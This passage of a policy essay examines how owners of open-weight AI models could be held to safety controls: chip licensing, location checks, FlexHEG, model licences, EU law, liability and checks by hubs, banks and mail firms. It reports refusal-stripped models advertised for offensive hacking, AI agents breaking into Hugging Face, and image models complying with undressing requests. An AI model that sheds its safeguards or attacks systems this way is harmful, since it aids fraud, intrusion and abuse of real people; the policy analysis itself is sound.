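Under a proposal called "offline licensing", a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, which the chipmaker or a regulator signs for that chip. The licence expires after a set time or amount of computation, and the owner then has to obtain another. The chip can check the signature without an internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing offline licensing alongside a "fixed set" mechanism, which would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a specified group of other chips. This restriction would make it harder to combine chips from many small purchases into one large training cluster.

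A stolen or smuggled chip with a 90-day licence would stop working within 90 days, and after 45 days on average if thefts are spread evenly over the licence period. This would restore the power to revoke access, one of the controls a developer loses when it releases a model, but that power would belong to whoever issues the licences. If a bank reported the bookkeeping firm for fraud, the issuer could refuse to renew the firm's licence.

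However, the licence works the same way whatever the chip is used for. An owner who secretly ran a model with its refusals removed would look like any other customer and get a new licence every time. Sending the fraudulent email takes an afternoon, so even a prompt refusal to renew would come too late to protect the 340 customers. A refusal might prevent a second fraud, unless the firm rented a processor elsewhere.

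### Location checks

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA H100 and H200 processors before the US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the controls, has too few resources to follow chips through long supply chains, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Location checks are meant to make smuggled chips easier to find.

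The leading method measures a delay. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes t milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most

d = 100 × t kilometres

from the landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the reply takes 8 milliseconds. The chip is then within 800 kilometres. Southern China is roughly 2,000 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but not nearer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore rates delay-based checks as harder to fake than GPS, and precise enough for export control although much less precise than GPS. A slow connection can make the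 result useless, since a reply after 30 milliseconds is compatible with both Singapore and China.

The calculation behind a location check also assumes that nobody has extracted the signing key from the chip. TEE.fail showed that keys can be extracted from server processors, but nobody has shown that the same attack works on the keys in AI chips.

The evidence on whether the checks are practical is mixed. The most careful assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It compared methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favoured delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It described the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and judged that the checks would help enforcement, but warned that their shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET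 also recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, and that one body keep track of where each chip should be, even when it changes hands.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool already lets customers verify the identity and location of their processors for BIS audits. On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors and that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. This is good evidence that location reporting works at scale with customers who cooperate, but weaker evidence that it works against smugglers.

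A chip's location is also incomplete evidence of how the chip is being used. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be serving an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check returns the same result in both cases. It would also return the same result for the bookkeeping firm's server whether its guardrails were all on or all deleted.

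### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, smaller "guarantee processor", which can sign claims about what the AI chip is doing and enforce any rules included in its firmware. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

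The enclosure is meant to protect against the person who holds the machine, which server TEEs do not do. It is still a design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes FlexHEGs as "conceptual" and lists limits on computation, limits on dataset size and checks on a model's architecture among the rules they might enforce.

Not every use needs a chip that destroys itself. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), an enclosure that merely shows signs of tampering is enough to verify claims, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. If the owner of a data centre has tampered with a share t of its chips and an inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

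1 − (1 − t)^n.

If an owner has altered 5% of its chips, an inspector who examines 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The bookkeeping firm has only one chip, and if inspectors visited one small firm in a thousand each year, it would have a 99.9% chance of avoiding inspection in any given year. Small owners would therefore need the version that disables itself, which is harder to build and would do more damage if it disabled itself by mistake.

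Gomes argues that such hardware is a better way to govern open-weight models than restricting their release. The chips could log training runs and cap the computation available to programs without an attestation. But Gomes points out that the most dangerous modifications take very little computation, which weakens the case for a cap. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 took the equivalent of eight processors running for eleven and a half days. A cap low enough to prevent that would also stop much ordinary work, and an owner who downloads a model that someone else has already modified does no training.

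A stricter rule would let the chip run only approved weights. It would stop stripped models, and of all the hardware controls it comes closest to binding the owner of an open-weight model. Like AttestLLM, it would also block a version that the bookkeeping firm had retrained for its own work, unless someone approved each new version. The rule would apply only to new chips, because the older processors that already run gpt-oss-120b have no guarantee processor. Owners could keep using those older processors until they wore out or became obsolete.

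### The Chip Security Act

Only location checks have come close to becoming law in the United States. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House on 15 May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before export. According to Legis1, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, and the department would have 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement.

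Later drafts differ in how much they require. The House Rules Committee's July draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would accept regular on-site audits, certifications by American companies that keep control of the chips, or delay-based checks. A text filed with the House Rules Committee (2025) in August allowed a year and required only technology that was "feasible and appropriate" at the time. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026), a congressman from Michigan, proposed a version for the annual defence bill that begins with an assessment of which mechanisms might work.

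The semiconductor industry has resisted the tracking requirements. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible (relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Foster has an interest in the bill and no written evidence, but the spread of Fleet Intelligence makes his account easier to believe.

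As of 3 December 2026 the Act was not law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), published by Senator Banks's office, reported that a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill would include the Act. By October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In December, Congress was still considering location trackers, after a scandal over the NVIDIA chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy had revived interest in chip exports. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing at up to 65%. That estimate covers several bills, so the Act's own chance could be lower.

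The Act would do almost nothing to bind an owner to a safety control. It concerns the location of exported chips, and a firm that buys a server in Ohio and keeps it there isn't exporting any. Supporters also stress that the Act wouldn't let anyone switch a chip off, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the sentence it quotes from the bill says only that the Act must not be read to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chipmaker could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a different law.

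### Security, privacy and trust between states

NVIDIA opposes built-in controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The security objection is strongest against expiring licences and self-disabling chips. Anyone who stole the key that signs licences could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely, and if the licensing service failed for longer than a licence lasts, everyone using the chips, including hospitals and banks, could lose their computers. A short licence stops a misused chip sooner but leaves less time to repair such a failure. Location checks carry less of this risk because a chip that fails one keeps working.

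The privacy objection is strongest against FlexHEG. A location check reveals where a machine is, which the owner of a data centre has often already told the authorities, whereas FlexHEG's guarantee processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer. Its designers intend it to prove that the owner has followed the rules without revealing anything else, and they want the hardware to be open source so that outsiders can confirm this. But even if the published design is harmless, the installed chip may not match it, and few owners could check. Gomes lists civil liberties among the unsolved problems for any such system, along with older hardware and the difficulty of running attestation at very large scale.

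Governments have the same worry about one another. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing performance in large clusters and China about 15%, and that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with graphics processors. A country that bought American chips with expiring licences would depend on the US government's willingness to renew them each time. Gomes proposes an international body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. No such body exists for AI chips, and a state that can make its own chips could leave the controls out.

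## Licences and law

Licences and laws rely on an owner's fear of a penalty and leave the owner physically able to remove a safety control. In the deterrence condition C + pL > V, they affect p, the chance of being caught, and L, the loss that follows, but not C, the cost of removal. Some researchers have proposed expiring chip licences that hardware would enforce, but a model licence is only a document setting the terms on which a developer lets people use a model.

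### What an owner agrees to

Meta wrote the best-known restrictive licences for open-weight models, beginning with the Llama family, which it launched in February 2023 (Fortune, *Meta brandishes open source AI models again*, 2026). Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), a person accepts the terms by clicking "I Accept" or by using or distributing any part of the model. An authorised employee can accept on behalf of an employer. The licensee may copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users has to ask Meta for a separate licence. Anyone who passes on the model, or a product that contains it, has to include a copy of the agreement.

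The agreement also incorporates Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids uses including fraud, spam, malicious code, weapons development, military applications and the unlicensed practice of a profession. Licensees also may not remove "usage restrictions or other safety measures", or help anyone else to do so.

If the bookkeeping firm switched to Llama 4, the fraudulent email to 340 customers would violate the model's licence terms, which ban fraud. Removing the model's refusals would also break the terms, even if the firm then used the model only for invoices. An honest firm could break them by accident, for instance if its agent gave clients tax advice that only a licensed professional may give. If the firm were based in the European Union, it couldn't use Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text), because Meta doesn't license them to people or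 companies based there. It could still use another company's product that contains one.

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, are standard licences that list forbidden uses, and any developer can attach one to a model. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with one. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, quote a clause that forbids using a model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". Such terms often forbid uses that the technical safeguards don't block. Henderson and Lemley point out that developers forbid unsupervised medical, legal and financial advice but release models that readily give it, so the licence may be the only control on those uses.

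If a licensee breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the licensee must delete the model and stop using it. The licensee also has to cover Meta's costs if a third party sues it over the licensee's use. But Meta has no right under the agreement to inspect a licensee's machines, so it has to learn of a breach some other way. If the licensee ignores the termination, Meta has to sue, and under the agreement disputes go to the California courts.

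Many models come with much looser terms. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses, and asks users in a short accompanying policy to obey the law. Meta has moved in the same direction, releasing Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed for agents on local machines, under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Developers also describe a model's intended uses in its model card, but Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts.

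### Whether a court would enforce the terms

In December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use rules. Developers had had obvious opportunities to sue. Licences for open image generators almost universally forbid sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people were using those models to make such images. Henderson and Lemley think that large developers could afford to sue, and that the main obstacle is their weak legal case.

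A software licence normally gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, and the licence gives permission on conditions, so a person who breaks a condition infringes. This works only if copyright protects the thing being copied. US copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers it contains, and the developer chooses only the data and the method. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning input into output.

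The best argument that copyright protects model weights is that it protects compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that nobody reads. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiled program is a translation of code that a person wrote, while weights don't translate anything a person wrote. They also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, since it usually doesn't own the data and automated tools do most of the selecting. Copyright probably protects the software that a developer supplies for running the model, but an owner can load the same weights in a different runtime.

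Without copyright, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has clicked to accept the terms. But people regularly upload copies elsewhere with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads one may never have agreed to anything. Meta's licence treats use of the model as acceptance, but US courts generally require that users had reasonable notice that the terms exist.

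In the United States, federal copyright law can make an otherwise valid contract unenforceable, because it overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that an ordinary contract isn't equivalent to copyright, and several other appeals courts have followed it. But in 2022 another appeals court refused to let the lyrics website Genius stop Google from copying material that Genius didn't own. In 2024 a California judge ruled that X, formerly Twitter, couldn't use terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users to create what was in effect a private copyright system.

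Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be the hardest terms to enforce under these rulings. Narrow rules on responsible use are more likely to be enforceable because they concern what someone does with the model, such as impersonating people, rather than whether they copy it. A developer that won such a case might still recover little money, since it would have to prove what the breach had cost it after giving the model away for free.

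Developers also have reasons not to enforce their licences in court. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so a ruling that enforced licence terms strictly would help the people suing them. Losing the case would weaken every developer's terms.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues view licences more favourably in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026). They consider the law on distributing models within applications "more settled", because courts have enforced open-source licence conditions. They cite the American case *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) and a 2024 case in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange. But both cases concerned software written by people, and they show that licence conditions are enforceable when the licensed work is protected by copyright. Henderson and Lemley object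 that model weights probably are not.

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) argue that AI companies can use their terms to opt out of parts of existing law, although very few users read them. Their argument is strongest for products that people can't use without first agreeing to the terms. Henderson and Lemley also think a contract can be valid in that situation. No reported case since 2024 appears to have tested a responsible-use rule against the owner of an open-weight model.

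A legislature can give a licence term more force. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of some generative systems to put a hidden mark in their output, and to require by contract that licensees preserve the system's ability to do so. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This statutory duty to stop applies whether or not anyone holds a copyright in the weights, but the developer still has to find out about the removal.

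Terms that no court would enforce can still influence people. Henderson and Lemley cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep to contracts even when the law doesn't require it, and a company may comply just to avoid an expensive lawsuit. The bookkeeping firm might keep Llama's refusals for that reason. A researcher who wants to test how easily the refusals can be removed might also leave them in place, because the Llama 3.2 licence's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for good-faith research. Such a ban therefore deters some people who are trying to improve safety but does little to stop people who already intend to break the law.

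### How often the terms get lost

Two large audits measured what happens to licences as models spread. The earlier one, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), collected licence information for 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face. It then searched GitHub for Python programs that load any of about 9,000 popular models, and found them in 136,375 projects. It counted a pairing of one model with one project as a violation if the project's licence conflicted with the model's. Of 362,424 pairings, it counted 128,568 (35.5%) as violations.

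In 84.9% of the violations, a project with a permissive licence, which allows almost anything, used a model with a licence written for machine learning. Machine-learning licences often restrict use, but only 0.4% of projects that used a model with one kept a licence of that kind.

The 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers defined a conflict. When they applied the European Union's standard table of compatible licences to the same pairings, the rate fell to 3.2%, and with a table from an earlier study it was 1.1%. They prefer their own figure because the other tables were made for ordinary software and don't cover restrictions on use. That is a good reason to distrust the 3.2%, but the 35.5% may be too high. A program that loads a model by name often doesn't contain the weights but downloads them from the original page, where the licence still is. The Llama 4 licence requires someone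 to provide a copy of the agreement only if they distribute the model or a product that contains it, so it isn't clear that every such program breaks the terms.

The audit also compared licence labels, not behaviour. A project may use its model harmlessly or for fraud, whichever licence it carries. The figure is best read as a measure of how often the next person to receive a model fails to learn about its restrictions, which matters because contracts bind only people who agreed to them.

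The "permissive-washing" audit covered duties that are much easier to fulfil. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't restrict what people do with a model, but require anyone who redistributes it to include the licence text and copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications built on them. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations had both.

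The researchers then followed the few models whose licensing paperwork was complete. Applications used these models in 2,104 cases and kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of them (5.75%). The researchers partly blame Hugging Face's design, which lets people choose a licence from a list of labels without adding the licence document. Copying a text file takes almost no effort and the developer gives up nothing by doing it, so most of these failures are probably careless. But if the document is lost, the next owner doesn't receive the restrictions on use that it contains.

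### Military use of Llama

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited, as evidence that such terms are hard to enforce. The allegation dates from November 2024, when Reuters reported on papers by Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutions, who had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised. Days later, it exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from its ban on military use.

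All the terms in the deterrence condition favoured the researchers. Their C was low because the weights were public. Their V may have been large, and L was close to zero because a Californian court has little power over a Chinese military institute. Outsiders learned of the project because the researchers published it, so p would also have been close to zero if they hadn't. Meta had already failed to retrieve a model once copies were circulating. In 2023 it sent copyright complaints about unofficial copies of the first Llama, but gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the complaints.

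### The EU AI Act

A law applies whether or not the owner agreed to it. The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", meaning people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone who runs a model at home as a hobby has no deployer's duties under the Act.

A business has few duties under the Act unless it uses AI for something classed as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants or judging whether a person should get a loan. Writing invoices and emails isn't classed as high-risk. If the bookkeeping firm were in the EU and used its agent to rank job applicants, it would be deploying a high-risk system. It would then have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An approval prompt or a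 log would help the firm meet these legal duties. The duties don't apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

An owner can also take on the heavier duties of a provider, the party that develops a system and puts it into use or on the market. An owner becomes a provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by putting a general-purpose system to a high-risk use. A firm that built a hiring tool around gpt-oss-120b would probably become a provider, since OpenAI didn't supply the model for that purpose. The firm would then have to assess the system's risks, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it.

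Separate rules for general-purpose models hardly affect people who remove a model's refusals. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training's computing power. Anthropic needed about 2,200 processor-hours to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3, and training a leading model takes millions. Someone who did the same and published the result would therefore fall far below the threshold.

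The Act also bans "nudification" apps, which generate sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This ban is another addition from the Digital Omnibus and applies from 2 December 2026. It clearly covers a business that offers such an app, even one that runs an open-weight model on its own server. It probably doesn't cover a person who makes such images at home, because the Act excludes personal use, but criminal law may. Many countries punish possession of child sexual abuse material however it was made. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones.

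### Liability for harm

Fraud is a crime whether the offender writes the email or has a model write it. The bookkeeping firm's director could go to prison for the message to the 340 customers, and so could a private person who sent it from home. US federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for fraud committed over electronic communications.

If the agent sends the wrong account number by mistake, the customers may be able to sue for negligence. A court would ask whether the firm had taken reasonable care, and a deleted approval prompt would be good evidence that it hadn't. The firm is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

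Product liability is less useful here. A new EU directive, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of negligence. A company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others counts as a manufacturer. But the directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover money sent to the wrong account. An owner who modifies a model only for personal use also wouldn't count as a manufacturer, because they don't supply it to anyone.

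### Laws against breaking locks

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and making or selling tools designed mainly to do so. It applies to private individuals, so it might seem to cover someone who removes a model's safeguards at home.

Henderson and Lemley think removing a model's refusal training almost certainly doesn't violate section 1201 of US copyright law, which bans circumventing access controls on copyrighted works. The owner of an open-weight model already has all the weights and doesn't have to bypass a control to reach them. Refusal training limits what the model tends to write, not access to a copyrighted work, and it is so fragile that people sometimes remove it by accident. The US Copyright Office reached the same conclusion in 2024. Researchers had asked for an exemption so that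 they could test AI systems safely, and the Office replied that they didn't need one because getting around guardrails, including by fine-tuning, isn't circumvention.

Section 1201 gives more protection to a developer who distributes encrypted weights and releases the key only to protected hardware, because extracting that key looks much more like circumventing an access control. The weights themselves may not be a copyrighted work, but the runtime and guardrail encrypted with them probably are. No court appears to have ruled on such a case. A private person who lost might pay little, since statutory damages are $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, although the developer can claim its actual losses instead. Criminal penalties apply only to people who act wilfully and for commercial or financial gain.

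The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is even less likely to apply. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person allowed to use a computer system doesn't break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a filter from a model one possesses is at most misuse. Using the model to break into somebody else's computer is still a crime.

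| Rule | Bookkeeping firm | Private person at home |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictive model licence | Binds if the firm accepted the terms and a court would enforce them | The same |
| AI Act duties for high-risk uses | From December 2027, if the firm is in the EU and has such a use | None for personal use |
| AI Act ban on nudification apps | Applies in the EU | Probably not for personal use, though criminal law may apply |
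| Fraud and negligence | Apply | Apply |
| Section 1201 | Applies to breaking a real lock, not to removing refusals | The same, but no criminal penalty without a financial motive |

### Why a visible firm has more to fear

Most of these laws punish what an owner does with a model. An owner who removes a model's refusals and then harms nobody has usually broken, at most, a licence that may not be enforceable. The law therefore gives owners a reason to keep a control mainly when they expect that removing it could lead to harm and that someone would trace the harm to them.

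The chance of being caught depends on several things going wrong for the owner. Write d for the probability that someone notices the harm, t for the probability that they then trace it to the owner, and a for the probability that a court or regulator then imposes a penalty. Then

p = d × t × a.

In the earlier example, removing a control is worth $5,000 (V) to the bookkeeping firm and costs it $1,200 (C). Suppose that d is 50%, a is 20% and the penalty (L) is $100,000. The firm's name is on its emails, it has clients and a bank account, and its staff could talk, so let t be 90%. This gives p = 9% and an expected penalty of $9,000. Adding C brings the total to $10,200, which is more than V, so the firm keeps the control.

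Suppose an anonymous person has the same V and C, but investigators have only a 1% chance (t) of tracing the harm. Then p is 0.1%, the expected penalty is $100, and the total of $1,300 is far below $5,000. Raising the penalty alone would deter this person only if L exceeded $3.8 million, which is more than most people could ever pay. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases comes almost entirely from t, which a legislature can't raise just by passing a stricter law.

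When Henderson and Lemley wrote, the developers of open image models hadn't sued anyone for misusing them, but San Francisco's City Attorney had sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. Such websites are easier for prosecutors to find because they have to attract customers. Investigators have nothing to trace when someone runs the same model at home and shows nobody the results.

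A firm that is visible to regulators may still break the rules if the penalty is small. The AI Act sets maximum fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover for most breaches, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices. The higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. If the bookkeeping firm has a turnover of €800,000, its maximum fine for most breaches is €24,000. Suppose it uses its agent to rank job applicants after December 2027 and removes the approval step that the Act requires. With p still at 9% and a euro counted as a dollar, the expected fine is at most $2,160. Adding C brings the total to $3,360, which is less than the $5,000 the firm gains by removing the step, so the fine alone wouldn't stop it. To deter the firm, regulators would have to raise p to about 16%.

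Prison can deter people who have too little money for a fine to matter, and it is the most serious threat to the director considering the fraudulent email. That email has to include an account number for the payment, which gives investigators a lead. A person who asks a stripped model for instructions and never acts on them leaves no such lead, and even a long sentence deters little when the chance of conviction is close to zero.

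## Checks held by parties outside the owner's machine

A supplier can refuse to help the bookkeeping firm before the fraudulent email goes out, while a court can punish the firm's director only afterward. The firm controls every layer on its server, but it downloaded the model from another party's website, its emails leave through a mail company, and any stolen money has to arrive in a bank account. The firm can't edit any of these suppliers' software.

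| Supplier | What it sees | What it can refuse | How an owner might do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub (a site for sharing models) | The files, their descriptions and the uploader's account | To host a model | Get a copy from somebody else |
| Cloud company | Who is renting, how many processors and for how long | An order or a customer | Buy processors, or use a smaller model |
| Online services such as email | What the agent does on the service | An action or an account | Change provider, or run the service in-house |
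| Banks and payment companies | Payer, payee, amount and past payments | A payment or a customer | Use another means of payment |
| Makers of physical goods such as synthetic DNA | The order and the customer | The order | Find another maker, or produce the goods |

### What each supplier can check

A cloud company has no control over the bookkeeping firm, which already owns a processor big enough for its model. It has more control over people who want the largest open-weight models, because running and retraining these takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues note. But stripping a model's refusals takes so little computing power that many honest customers order just as much. To find out which customers are doing it, the company would have to look inside their machines, and customers with confidential data would object. Gomes adds that programs such as Ollama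 let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

A mail company can notice when a small firm sends 340 nearly identical messages about a new bank account in one afternoon, and it can hold them until someone at the firm answers the phone. It can do this even though it can't tell whether the change of bank is real. The check works equally well whether or not the model still refuses harmful requests, because the mail company checks the action and not the model. Some services could also require attestation before accepting an agent's requests.

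A service can't enforce a rule against misuse it doesn't detect. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid using the site to manage the servers that direct an attack. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they ran their command system on unspecified public services, and the attack went ahead.

Banks are better placed to stop the fraud because the money has to pass through them. A customer's bank can warn that the name on the new account isn't the client's, and the receiving bank can freeze the account after the first complaint. Payment companies can also pressure other suppliers. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 because payment processors pressed it to. Payment companies could also use this power to shut out lawful businesses they find embarrassing,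 and those businesses would have little recourse.

A company that makes DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. An owner who has removed every safeguard from a model and obtained a working design from it still needs the physical DNA. Tse and colleagues count mandatory checks of this kind towards a society's resilience, which in their framework helps determine how capable a model can be before publishing it becomes unacceptable. An owner might still avoid the check by finding a company that doesn't screen orders, or have the equipment and skill to make the DNA without one.

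Coverage matters for every supplier in the table. Suppose n suppliers sell the same thing and each refuses a suspicious owner with independent probability s. The owner then gets it from at least one of them with probability

1 − sⁿ.

If ten mail companies each independently refuse the owner 80% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts is 89%. But payment fraud also needs a bank account. If five banks each independently refuse 90% of the time, the chance of getting an account is 41%, and the chance of getting both services is 0.89 × 0.41, or about 37%. Competing suppliers therefore weaken a check, while a plan that needs several kinds of supplier is easier to stop. If the mail companies shared the names of customers they had refused and always followed one another's decisions, the chance that at least one accepts would fall from 89% to 20%.

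### Hugging Face's rules and removals

A hub can inspect the model itself. The largest hub, Hugging Face, has a content policy, archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, that bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content intended to generate malicious code. Such content is "subject to immediate action", which can include removing it and suspending or closing the uploader's account. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must also take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material.

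Some of Hugging Face's checks protect only the person downloading a model. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, explains that an outside company scans uploaded models for malicious code. The scan can find a virus hidden in a model file, but it doesn't check whether the model will write viruses on request. To find models that will, Hugging Face relies partly on user reports. Each report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, so it may also alert people who want to save a copy of the model.

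Hugging Face applies the ban on hacking tools unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer, found that in early October Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader said had its refusals removed "for offensive cyber". In November the same uploader still offered another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, and claimed it refused just 7.5% of harmful requests. Other uploaders advertised models for attacks. One described a modified GLM-5.3 as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed to have tested it on producing working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

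The word "designed" is part of the difficulty. Thousands of models on the site have had their refusals removed, and few of their makers mention hacking. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Such a model will help a novelist or a security tester as readily as an attacker, so it is hard to say that anyone designed it for attacks.

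GitHub handles a similar problem by looking at context. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* lists evidence such as how a project is configured and marketed, what its documentation contains and which sites it links to. Under such a test, Hugging Face would have had good grounds to remove several of the models that Stokel-Walker found, because their uploaders advertised them for attacks. But a test based on marketing mostly catches people who advertise, since an uploader can delete a few words from the description and publish the same weights.

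Opinions differ on whether a hub should host stripped models. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research, while Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that such models help professionals investigate flaws, but considers a determined criminal who can strip a model without help a smaller problem than a site that supplies stripped models to everyone.

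NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. NVIDIA has a large stake in local models because it makes the processors that many people use to run them. In July it joined more than 200 companies and organisations in signing an open letter in favour of open weights.

### Hosted apps without filters

Hugging Face has much more control over its Spaces, which are apps that visitors use in a browser while the model runs on a server. Like any customer of a hosted model, a visitor to a Space can't delete a filter.

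*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, found that only 3% of the popular image and video Spaces it examined checked their output, and none checked the visitor's prompt or picture. Those that checked the output usually relied on Stable Diffusion's safety checker from 2022. Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task on 25 June 2026, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produced images or video.

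An app without a filter does little harm if its model refuses or can't comply. Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested the models behind the leading image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress a person in an AI-generated picture. Seven of the nine models did so at the first plain request.

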